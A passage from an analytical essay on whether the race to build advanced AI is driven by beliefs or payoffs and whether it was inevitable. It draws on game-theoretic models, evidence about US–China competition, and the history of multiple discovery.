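Some philosophers would reject the conclusion even if a replacement were certain. Glover discusses the Solzhenitsyn principle, named after the Russian novelist's line that lies may come into the world, but not through him. On this view, people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, so an engineer could refuse to build a dangerous AI while knowing that a colleague would build it instead. Glover thinks this can amount to putting one's own clean hands ahead of other people's welfare. Bernard Williams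 had defended a similar view with the case of a traveller who can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth. Williams claimed only that it isn't obvious the traveller should shoot. Someone who agrees with him can accept every claim about rivals in the replaceability argument and still deny that it settles what to do.

### Sooner is not the same as anyway

The replaceability argument is about whether anyone builds advanced AI. A developer can also change when it arrives.

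Glover distinguishes effects that depend on passing a threshold from effects that add up. In an election, one vote usually changes nothing, because the result depends on passing a fixed threshold. During a power shortage, one household's heater might lengthen the blackout by a hundredth of a second, which nobody notices, but every heater adds something. To show why such small harms count, Glover imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, though no bandit has done any of them noticeable harm. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

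Whether anyone ever builds advanced AI may be like the election, but the date is more like the blackout. Suppose a hundred teams contribute equally to bringing advanced AI forward by two years. Each team accounts for about a week. Each can truthfully say that somebody else would have built it, but each has still removed a week in which people could have prepared.

A leading developer that slows down probably slows progress by more than its own share of the work, because its rivals learn from it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that competitors can train their models on the outputs of a better one, and that no AI company can currently keep a determined state from stealing its models. *On Inevitability* adds that the few people able to advance the frontier keep moving between the same companies and take their methods with them. A rival might therefore slow down when the leader does because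 it has less to copy, even if the leader's example doesn't sway it. Anthropic assumes something like this about China when it urges the United States not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

Building AI earlier could save lives. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI does for medicine what he hopes, a two-year delay would mean many more such deaths. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers get half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

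A careful developer has to weigh the benefit of its caution against the harm of speeding up the race. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless developer wins the race and 10% if a careful one does. A careful company that joins with a 30% chance of winning lowers the overall risk to 17%. But if its entry makes everyone rush, and this adds three percentage points to both risks, the overall risk returns to 20%, the same as if the company had stayed out. Nobody has measured either effect. *On Inevitability* doubts that there is any safe way to build superintelligence. If that is right, the careful company's entry has no safety benefit to offset the harm of speeding up the race.

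Amodei now says that building AI too fast is "reckless", and that developers must slow down how fast they improve it. He can say this and still defend building it, because the argument that someone else will build it justifies, at most, keeping up with rivals. A company could do its safety research and set a good example while level with its rivals. To justify pulling ahead, it would also have to claim that a lead makes everyone safer. If every leading developer only kept up with its rivals, none of them would be the first to speed up.

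## Is the AI race driven by beliefs or by payoffs?

The leading developers have sped up, and the simplest explanation is that AI brings companies customers and governments military strength. If so, they would be racing even if nobody had ever called the race inevitable. The rival explanation is that they are racing because of what they believe about one another or about the rewards of winning, and that some of those beliefs are false.

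### The case for payoffs

Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. He thinks only money and physics limit them. American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into new data centres, according to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

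An AI company that stopped spending would soon lose customers. The American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, cite the view that users increasingly switch between models based on cost and convenience, and add that the leading laboratories change places on the leaderboards every month. They take this as a warning that a lead may not bring lasting profits, but it also gives developers a reason not to fall behind. A developer whose customers can easily switch has to keep up with its competitors even if it isn't concerned about China.

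Governments have their own reasons to race. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, has said that in military AI "speed wins", and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose aims differ from those of the people using it. The war in Ukraine, which *The Tragedy of Productivity* uses as an illustration, shows one possible source of such pressure. By one account, about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because the enemy jams the radio signal or the target is out of range. Drone makers on both sides are therefore experimenting with drones that recognise targets on their own. An army losing drones to jamming would want this whatever it believed about the enemy's research plans. This is good evidence that armies at war want more autonomous weapons, but weak evidence about whether a government at peace would race to superintelligence.

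### Racing at an expected loss

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that rational players would race to build advanced AI even if it is so dangerous that their payoffs seem to favor restraint.

Suppose Alder and Birch are both close to deploying advanced AI. Let V be what the AI is worth if it is safe, π the probability that it is safe, D the harm to each company if it isn't, and I the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes the whole prize, then

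- deploying first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I,
- coming second is worth −(1 − π)D.

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines because an AI that escapes control harms everyone, no matter who built it. The term cancels out when Alder compares the two lines, so Alder prefers deploying first to coming second whenever πV is greater than I, however terrible the disaster would be.

If V is 100, π is 80%, D is 500 and I is 10, deploying first is worth 80 − 100 − 10 = −30, and coming second is worth −100. Alder therefore deploys even though it expects a loss. With the other numbers unchanged, this happens whenever V is between 12.5 and 137.5, a range Tan calls the "suicide region". Doubling the harm raises the top of the range to 262.5 and leaves the bottom unchanged. A worse disaster therefore creates more situations in which developers deploy at an expected loss, without deterring any of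 them from deploying.

The weak point is the assumption that Birch will certainly deploy if Alder doesn't, which gives Alder −100 for coming second. Tan makes this assumption openly, writing that in a race already under way the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". But suppose that if Alder waits, Birch deploys only with probability p, and that both get 0 if neither deploys. Waiting is then worth −100 × p to Alder, and deploying is still worth −30, so Alder should deploy only if it thinks p is above 30%.

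| Harm from a disaster (D) | Deploying first beats coming second if V is above | Deploying first brings an expected gain if V is above | With V at 100, deploying beats waiting if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | Any value, deploying is always better |
| 500 | 12.5 | 137.5 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 65% |
| 5,000 | 12.5 | 1,262.5 | 93% |

The last column gives a tipping probability like those in the earlier games, and it rises with the harm. The size of the disaster stops mattering only when the rival is certain to deploy. So this model, which seems to make beliefs irrelevant, has the "regardless of us" claim as a premise. That premise may well be true in the last weeks of a race, the stage Tan has in mind, but it can't explain how the two sides got there.

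Tan adds another reason to race, which he calls the saviour premium. If Alder thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and Birch's only 70%, then coming second is worth −150 to Alder instead of −100. Alder would then deploy first even if V were zero, because deploying first would be worth −110. This is the mathematical form of the argument "better us than them". The premium grows with D, so the developers who fear disaster most have the most reason to hurry. But Alder and Birch can't both be the safer builder, so if each believes that it is, at least one of them is racing because of a mistake.

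### One determined racer is enough

*The Tragedy of Productivity*, by Ali Dasdan (December 2025, revised November 2026), covers any number of players and does not assume that anyone is about to deploy. Its main result is that the only equilibrium of a single round is for everyone to accelerate. This requires that accelerating be dominant for each player and that all players prefer universal restraint to universal acceleration.

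Dasdan argues that both conditions are plausible for AI. A developer that accelerates while others hold back may capture the whole market, and one that holds back while others accelerate may disappear. He doesn't claim to have established either condition, and he allows that the game may be a stag hunt. He also admits that a developer that expects to win may not prefer universal restraint. It would do so only if the danger outweighed the prize and the developer took the danger seriously.

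The revision corrects an error in the theorem, and the correction matters more for AI than the original result. Earlier versions stated that if acceleration is the only equilibrium, it must be dominant for every player. That is true when the players are identical but can be false when they differ. In Dasdan's counterexample, one player has the payoffs of a simple stag hunt (3, 2, 1 and 0) and the other has those of a prisoner's dilemma (3, 4, 1 and 0). Call them Alder and Birch. Alder would hold back if Birch did. But Birch does better by racing whatever Alder does, and Alder knows this, so both race and get 1 each.

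Alder is right that its rival would race whatever Alder did, but an outside observer couldn't distinguish this case from one in which the rival, like Alder, preferred mutual restraint and raced only because Alder frightened it. The payoff view therefore requires only one powerful player who would race whatever the others did, while the belief view requires that player to be imaginary.

Dasdan also calculates how well players must be able to monitor one another for restraint to last over many rounds. In the earlier example, Birch had to care about each round at least a third as much as the one before, assuming Alder would always catch it cheating. If Alder would catch it only half the time, Birch has to care at least half as much, and if Alder would catch it one time in ten, at least five sixths as much. These results assume that there are no false alarms. So even where racing is dominant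 in a single round, the outcome over many rounds depends partly on what the players can see of each other, and not on the payoffs alone.

### Is China a determined racer?

In Washington, politicians from both parties usually see China as the rival determined to race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, as saying "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, as saying "we want to win against China".

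Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned about talk of an AI race with Stephen Cave in 2018, thinks the belief is mostly wrong. In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he wrote that the contest between America and China to dominate the world through AI began as a fiction and in important ways remained one. He argued that a race needs two sides, and that almost only people in the West described AI this way. He does think American companies are racing, and one of his articles is titled *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

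Transformer's article, by one of his co-authors, extends the evidence into 2026. China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and is mainly about spreading AI through ordinary industries. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has made no concerted effort to centralize the country's computing power, which a state AGI project would probably need. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which benefit countries that use them widely rather than those that get them first. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer whose chief executive does want AGI, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, less than a sixth of what Microsoft invested in OpenAI.

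Some evidence points the other way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* notes that China's government announced a trillion yuan of investment in AI and robotics, and reportedly told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI too. Arbel and Tokson report Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. If that is true, those companies are trying hard to keep up, though training on a leader's answers is a poor way to overtake it.

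By October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still found that China was not obviously talking or behaving as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". The 2025 claim has therefore held up fairly well as a description of what the Chinese government says and visibly does, but it is less certain that it describes what the government wants. A government would not disclose a secret project in a Five-Year Plan. These writers also draw on one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

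Limited resources may also explain China's restraint. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that betting everything on AGI would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital than American ones. If that is the main reason, payoffs are holding China back, and a larger supply of chips could lead China to race for AGI, as Washington believes it already does.

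The history of the belief that China was racing also counts against the idea that it fulfilled itself. In 2017, American officials and executives began to worry about losing to China. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Nine years later, no such Chinese project is visible. If the belief was false in 2017, it met Merton's requirement that a self-fulfilling prophecy start with a false belief, but it hasn't yet come true of the Chinese government.

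American talk of an AI race may still help to cause one. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, told Transformer about a meeting she attended in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. A Chinese participant there complained that the opening line of America's AI Action Plan, about a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who wanted safeguards. This is only one remark at one meeting, but it describes how the belief in a race could fulfil itself, with American talk weakening the people in China who would argue for holding back.

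### Is the prize real?

Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that the rival is racing, while other critics doubt that winning is worth much. Arbel and Tokson argue that, unlike the race to the Moon, the AI race has no finish line, so a country that gets ahead has to stay ahead. They think this would be hard because knowledge of AI leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI later used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. It kept its methods secret, but competitors could see that the approach worked, and DeepSeek matched o1 within four months.

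Arbel and Tokson's claim that leads are brief and rivals catch up almost completely challenges Tan's assumption that the winner takes everything. Tan's model includes the loser's share of the prize, and a large enough share makes the suicide region disappear. With V, π, D and I as in the first example, that share would have to be about 48%. A share of 25% would only raise the bottom of the region from 12.5 to 25. Racing makes little sense if Arbel and Tokson are right, but most of the incentive to race remains if knowledge leaks more slowly than they claim.

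Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last. A few companies and countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because these depend on manufacturing skill that is hard to copy. AI that improves itself could also turn a small lead into a large one. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and hardware shortages to prevent this. Rendall and colleagues, writing five months later, thought the early stages of self-improvement were arguably already visible, because AI agents now do so much AI engineering. Nobody knows how far self-improvement will go, and the value of winning the race depends heavily on that.

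In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, accepts that people are racing but denies that this shows they are in a race. She imagines chess champions fiercely playing chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but they have misunderstood what would benefit them. She then compares AI developers to cities that are each hauling a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, and a city has no reason to want one just because the others are hauling theirs in.

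The distinction matters, Grace argues, because developers use the race to excuse imposing great risks on other people and not trying to coordinate with rivals they assume to be immovable. Both excuses require that going fast really is in each racer's interest. Her Trojan horse comparison omits a possibility that Tan's model includes. The soldiers in the horse sack only the city that let them in, but an AI that escapes control might harm everyone, including developers that held back. If a rival is certain to build such an AI, holding back gives no protection, so a developer again has to judge what its rival will do.

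### Two kinds of belief

People who say that beliefs drive the race may mean beliefs about different things. A government can be wrong about whether its rival will race (p in the example above) or about what it would get by winning, which depends on V, π, D and the loser's share. Nobody has yet sold superintelligence or lost control of it, so all of these are estimates, and anyone who says that payoffs drive the race can only mean that estimated payoffs do.

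The two views still differ, because a mistake about a rival has different results from a mistake about the prize. If Alder wrongly thinks that Birch will race, Alder's own racing can make Birch race, and so make the belief true. An overestimate of the prize can also start a race, and that race would depend on a belief too, but racing wouldn't make the belief true. The overestimate would be an ordinary error, like those investors make in a bubble, and better evidence about the technology could correct it, even if nobody learned anything about their rivals.

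But beliefs can also create payoffs. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how the backers of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres, justify it by the need to stay competitive in the AI race. Once a company has built the data centres, it can't recover the money, so only the remaining cost of deploying matters to its decision. If Alder has already spent 8 of the 10 that deployment costs in Tan's model, it will prefer deploying first to coming second whenever V is above 2.5. Before spending anything, it would have needed V to be above 12.5. Beliefs can also create payoffs through government spending. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while companies such as Palantir and Scale AI were warning about China and winning defence contracts. An economist measuring those companies' incentives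 today would find real revenue, some of which exists because officials believed in a race.

People can also support the same policy for different reasons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's observation that some officials want to win a race to superintelligence, while others think superintelligence is a fantasy and want to stay ahead in an important technology. Both groups may vote for the same data centres, so it is hard to tell from a government's actions which belief, if any, led to them.

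### What would tell them apart

A developer driven by fear of a rival should slow down on learning that the rival is far behind, while the news should make little difference to one driven by revenue. Tan's model is based on payoffs, but its prediction matches the one for fear. He predicts that a leader with reliable proof that its rival can't deploy for a long time would "step off the ledge" and go back to weighing the danger against the gain.

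The gap between American and Chinese spending comes closest to a test, and American developers haven't slowed down in response to it. That fits the payoff view but isn't conclusive. Each American company had other American companies close behind it, so proof that China was behind could have reassured the government without reassuring any of them. Many officials also never accepted that China was behind in ambition. Anthropic's promise to delay if it is clearly well ahead would be a better test if it came into play, because the company would be acting on its own measured lead. Showing who is behind also carries a risk. Tan expects that a side which learns that its rival is about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

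The order of events is also evidence, because a fear that caused a decision should have come before it. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety, and DeepSeek released R1 the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used R1 to defend a decision already made, saying it showed Trump had been right to revoke the order. R1 could hardly have caused that decision, though the administration's older fears about China could have.

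Even when laboratories react to news of a rival, their reason can be unclear. After OpenAI released o1, other laboratories changed direction. They had learned both that a competitor was ahead and that a method many had only speculated about worked. Either would make them hurry, the first out of fear and the second because the payoff was closer. Separating the two effects would require a case where laboratories learned of a rival's lead but nothing about the technology, or one where an outsider with no wish to compete gave a discovery to everyone at once.

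Arbel and Tokson think the race metaphor may create the rivalry it describes. Yet they expect that if governments stopped talking about a race, ordinary competition would keep development going, and companies would just take more time to test their systems. So even two of the strongest critics of the race story think companies are building AI mostly because of the payoffs, and blame the belief for some of the speed and much of the carelessness. That seems a reasonable guess about companies, but no country with a frontier AI industry has tried dropping the race talk.

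The clearest evidence that beliefs matter comes from export controls, where two American administrations both spoke of a race but adopted opposite policies. Senior officials under Biden feared that whoever reached AGI first would dominate permanently, so they restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Several of Trump's advisers don't expect AGI soon, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea that it is imminent "a distraction". For David Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", and on that view selling chips to China helps the United States win. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips there under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues see this as a sign that the United States isn't consistently racing to superintelligence.

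Lobbying explains part of the change, since Nvidia wanted to sell the chips and the two administrations listened to different companies. But both administrations believed that China was a determined competitor, and they disagreed about whether to sell it the chips because their estimates of what there was to win were different. Trying to slow the race by persuading Washington that China isn't racing would not have resolved that disagreement.

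## Does the history of invention show that advanced AI was bound to come?

If advanced AI was going to arrive anyway, it would matter less whether fear or profit drives the AI race. Amodei wrote that the invention of the transistor had probably made powerful AI inevitable. The main historical evidence for this kind of claim is multiple discovery, in which separate people or teams independently make the same invention or finding. For example, Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both worked out natural selection. If Darwin had died as a child, Wallace would still have had the idea. Perhaps any company now building AI could likewise be replaced by another.

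### Counting multiples

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for every parallel case they could find between 1420 and 1901. They found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway. Given railways and electric motors, they asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and that it doesn't depend on any one inventor.

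In 1961, thirteen years after his essay on self-fulfilling prophecies, Merton published a larger study of "multiples", his term for discoveries made independently by more than one person. Of the 264 he examined, 179 had been made by two people, 51 by three, and 34 by four or more. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his bolder hypothesis that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that seem to have had only one discoverer. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished when he died, and other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing about his. But the hypothesis is hard to test, because researchers usually stop working on a problem when they hear that somebody has solved it, so we often can't tell whether anyone else was close to the same discovery.

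In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the American law professor Mark Lemley (2011) argues that even the most celebrated inventions were made by two or more people independently at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed for telephone patents on the same day. Lemley also cites evidence that between 90% and 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against people who invented the product independently. He thinks simultaneous invention is common because a new demand or a cheaper component sets many people to work at once, because most inventions are small steps from the last one, and because physics limits the number of solutions. All of this applies to AI, where developers read the same research, use similar chips and want many of the same customers.

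John Howells and Ron Katznelson say in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (IPWatchdog, 2011) that Lemley has his facts wrong about Edison, the Wright brothers, James Watt and others. In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley complained that their paper was full of personal attacks. Such disputes are difficult partly because it's hard to decide what counts as the same invention. Many people built steam engines, but far fewer designed one with a separate condenser, Watt's great improvement. The broader the description, the more inventors there are and the more inevitable the invention looks. "Advanced AI" is a very broad description that covers both systems their makers understand and can control and systems they can't, so showing that somebody would have built advanced AI doesn't show which kind they would have built.

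### Rarer than the lists suggest

Ogburn, Thomas and Merton searched for multiples, so their lists show that parallel discovery happens but not how often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews research that tried to measure its frequency. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics, and 63% said that another researcher had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. Only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten on any given project was about 2.5%. A later study of structural biology found nearly the same figure, 2.9%. Researchers in that field usually deposit their protein models in a confidential database before publication, so the study could also include the work of teams that came second.

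Simultaneous patents are rarer still. Until 2013, the US patent office held an inquiry when two applicants claimed the same invention. Even if all 1,329 inquiries decided from 1998 to 2014 were real cases of simultaneous invention, they would amount to about 0.02% of patents.

Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If somebody else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does within twenty years is between 54% and 67%. He points out that this assumes the chance stays the same every year and treats all ideas alike. Many people work on a famous problem, but there may be nobody else working on the idea in a minor paper. He thinks independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people already know will be big.

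Advanced AI is surely one of those ideas, so the 2% to 3% figure is much too low for it. But when many people work on a problem, it is because they expect the solution to be valuable and within reach. If they had expected less of AI, fewer would have been working on it.

Researchers who cannot read one another's work also tend to diverge in what they study. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the titles of papers published on the two sides grew less alike each year until the war ended. Soviet and American mathematics diverged similarly during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for twenty years on a problem of a kind that Soviet mathematicians had studied extensively. So when American and Chinese laboratories produce similar models within months of each other, the reason may be less the nature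 of the technology than how closely they follow each other's work.

### Chance and effort

Multiples, in which several people independently make the same discovery, would be common even if every discovery were largely luck. In *Creativity in Science*, Simonton (2004) explains scientific discovery mainly by chance, ahead of logic, genius and the spirit of the times. A simple version of his chance model shows that a long list of multiples proves little about inevitability.

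Suppose 100 researchers are each looking for the same thing, and each has a 1% chance of finding it within ten years, whatever the others do. On average there will be one success. But the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance of exactly one success is also about 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more. These are close to the figures given by the Poisson distribution, which describes how often an unlikely event happens when it has many opportunities. If the average number of successes is m, the chance of exactly k successes is

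mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1.

Suppose there are 100 possible discoveries like this, each with its own 100 researchers. In ten years they will make about 63 of the discoveries and miss 37. About 26 of the 63, or 42%, will be multiples. A historian would have no record of the 37 that nobody made, and might well conclude from the 63 that discoveries are inevitable, since so many people made the same ones independently.

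If half the researchers leave, the average number of successes falls to 0.5. The remaining researchers make only 39 of the discoveries in ten years, although 23% of those are still multiples.

| Average number of successes per possible discovery | Made within ten years | Not made | Multiples among those made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 95% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 61% | 23% |
| 1 | 63% | 37% | 42% |
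| 2 | 86% | 14% | 69% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 84% |

Merton's cases fit this model fairly well. With an average of one success, 70% of multiples should have two discoverers and 23% should have three. The actual figures were 68% and 19%, although he found nearly twice as many cases with four or more discoverers as the model predicts. The fit doesn't show that researchers miss 37% of possible discoveries, because simulations that allow for news of a success, or for some problems being easier than others, produce a similar pattern of multiples but different numbers of missed discoveries. The top row of the table, which matches the rate Clancy reports for academic papers, probably overstates how many are missed, because people who hear of someone else's success usually give up before they can become a second discoverer.

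In this model, halving the effort doubles the average wait from ten years to twenty, but it has much less effect on whether the discovery ever comes. After fifty years, the chance that somebody has made it is over 99% with all the researchers and 92% with half of them. Multiples can therefore be common even if effort strongly affects the date of discovery.

Merton himself recognised that effort matters. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become virtually inevitable when enough knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. He noted that historians know who succeeded but seldom how many others tried and failed. He also warned funders who wanted to avoid duplicated work that if they supported too few researchers, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at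 least for a while.

Directing attention to the right problem can matter as much as talent. Simonton describes how Herbert Simon, a psychologist and Nobel laureate, asked eight mathematically skilled colleagues over lunch for a smooth formula to fit some data. The data followed one simple curve for small values and another for large ones. Within minutes, five of them found the radiation formula that had won Max Planck a Nobel Prize. Simon took this as evidence that discovery needs no special genius. But he had told his colleagues what data to explain and what sort of answer to look for, which physicists had taken years to establish.

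Expectations influence how much effort people make, especially when research is expensive. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes a loop in which society's expectations of science partly shape its needs, and those needs help decide which science gets done. It mentions large particle colliders, whose possible breakthroughs have to justify their cost. The United States began building one in Texas but cancelled it in 1993. Physicists found the Higgs boson, one of the particles it might have detected, at a European collider in 2012. Nobody has yet built a collider as powerful as the Texas one would have been, so anything that only it could have found is still undiscovered. Frontier AI resembles these colliders more than it resembles the telephone, because an inventor with a workshop can't train a leading model.

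Rivalry can also make people work harder. Merton cites a survey in which eminent American scientists named it as a spur to their work more often than anything except curiosity. Lemley suggests that inventors may hurry for fear that a competitor will get the patent. He thinks this may be a good reason to have patents, though he admits that the historical support is uneven. If he is right, some multiples happened when they did because the inventors were racing, so they aren't evidence that the invention would have arrived at the same time without a race.

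### Technological determinism and its critics

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a path that human choices can do little to alter. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber held a strong version of it. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but few biologists took any notice, and in 1900 three botanists independently rediscovered the laws within a few months of each other. According to Simonton, Kroeber wrote in 1917 that genetics was discovered in 1900 "because it could have been discovered only then". Mendel's work shows that the laws could be discovered at least 34 years earlier.

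The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a milder determinism in his 1967 essay *Do Machines Make History?* He thought technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order, because different people often invent the same thing at about the same time, inventions seldom go far beyond existing knowledge, and technical progress is to some extent predictable. But he concluded that determinism applies mainly to a particular period of history, when markets have unleashed technical change and the institutions for guiding it are still weak. On his account, a technology may look unstoppable because people have not yet built institutions that could stop it.

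In the 1980s, sociologists developed a rival approach called the social construction of technology. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the bicycle as an example. Athletic young men liked the dangerous high-wheeled bicycles of the 1870s, but many women and older men wanted something safer. When air-filled tyres appeared, some people saw them as a cure for vibration and others as an ugly nuisance, until racers showed that they were faster. These disagreements, and not engineering alone, produced the modern bicycle. This is a good argument that more than one design was possible, but it gives little reason to think that people might never have had bicycles. The choice of design may matter more for AI than it did for bicycles, since it could determine whether anyone can control the result.

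In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later founded GovAI, argues that each side can be right at a different scale. Local choices can shape one product over a few years, but over longer periods military and economic competition limits what whole societies can choose. A society that rejects a useful technology may fall behind those that adopt it, lose a war to them or have to copy them. Japan, for example, did little to develop its firearms during two centuries of peace under the Tokugawa shoguns, then quickly adopted Western weapons after American warships arrived in 1853.

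Dafoe's argument is a stronger reason to expect advanced AI than any list of inventions that several people made independently, because it explains why societies would keep wanting it. It also helps explain why some possible technologies don't arrive. Dolly the sheep, a clone, was born in 1996, but no scientist has credibly reported cloning a person. Many countries ban human cloning, and they lose no military or economic advantage by doing so.

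But this kind of competition takes effect after a country that rejected a weapon loses a war. No country has yet suffered for lack of superintelligence, so for now governments and companies are responding to a forecast of such competition. Heilbroner's emphasis on institutions also suggests that an enforceable agreement could weaken the competition itself.

The most direct statement of long-run inevitability is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. It holds that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture doesn't cover when this will happen or who will do it. Bostrom also thinks people can influence the order in which technologies arrive, and he recommends speeding up protective ones and delaying dangerous ones. So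 someone can accept the conjecture and still want to delay advanced AI until researchers know how to control it.

People who think AI will come soon need a further argument, and many of them extend past trends into the future. Fisher and Severini point out that the result depends heavily on the choice of curve. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams wrongly predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, though his curve fit the past reasonably well. Theodore Modis, a critic of such forecasts, prefers curves that level off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use that also matched the past reasonably well. He expected use to settle at about 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%.

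A steady trend can also conceal a large rise in effort. Fisher and Severini cite research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which suggests that the productivity of research halves about every thirteen years, so keeping up the pace of discovery takes twice as much research effort each time. Bloom and colleagues found that the regular doubling in the density of computer chips, known as Moore's law, came to require more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Anyone who extends the trend assumes that people will keep paying for more and more researchers. They may do so partly because they believe the trend will continue, as the chip industry's own forecasts suggest.

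### The record of AI

Backpropagation, the method that developers use to train nearly all modern AI models, is an example of what Merton called a multiple, a discovery that several people make independently. A neural network is a program whose output depends on the strengths of many connections between simple units. Backpropagation calculates how much each connection contributed to an error, so that the program can adjust all of them. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the underlying calculation in 1970. Paul Werbos developed it in a 1974 doctoral thesis, David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at it by 1985, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986.

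At least five people or groups therefore found the method within sixteen years, which is good evidence that no single inventor was essential but weaker evidence that the timing was fixed. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published an influential book on the limits of simple neural networks, and interest in the field fell. Few people were looking for a way to train larger networks when Linnainmaa and Werbos did their work, and few noticed it. Merton thought that one use of multiples was to give a neglected discovery another chance, and backpropagation was discovered several times before it was widely noticed.

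The method became far more powerful when researchers had faster chips. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won an image recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network called AlexNet, which they trained in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. LeCun had been training networks of the same general kind since the 1980s. A group in Switzerland had used similar chips and methods to win smaller contests in 2011, so this breakthrough was also nearly a multiple.

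Video game players had paid for those chips without caring whether neural networks worked. This makes the "eventually" claim more plausible, because a necessary part of AI can arrive without anybody believing in AI. The date can also depend heavily on events outside the field. If games had been less popular, researchers would probably have had to wait longer. Since then, the money for chips has increasingly come from people who do believe in AI.

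The speed with which developers match one another's models doesn't show that the advances were inevitable, because the followers might not have made them at the same time if the leader had not gone first. When DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 within months, it already knew that the approach worked, so this was not independent discovery in Merton's sense.

A better example of independent work in modern AI is the variational autoencoder, a kind of network that learns to generate new data such as images. One group in Amsterdam and another at DeepMind published nearly the same method within a month of each other, in December 2013 and January 2014. If either group had never started, the method would have appeared at almost the same time. However, researchers could test both versions cheaply, without billions of dollars.

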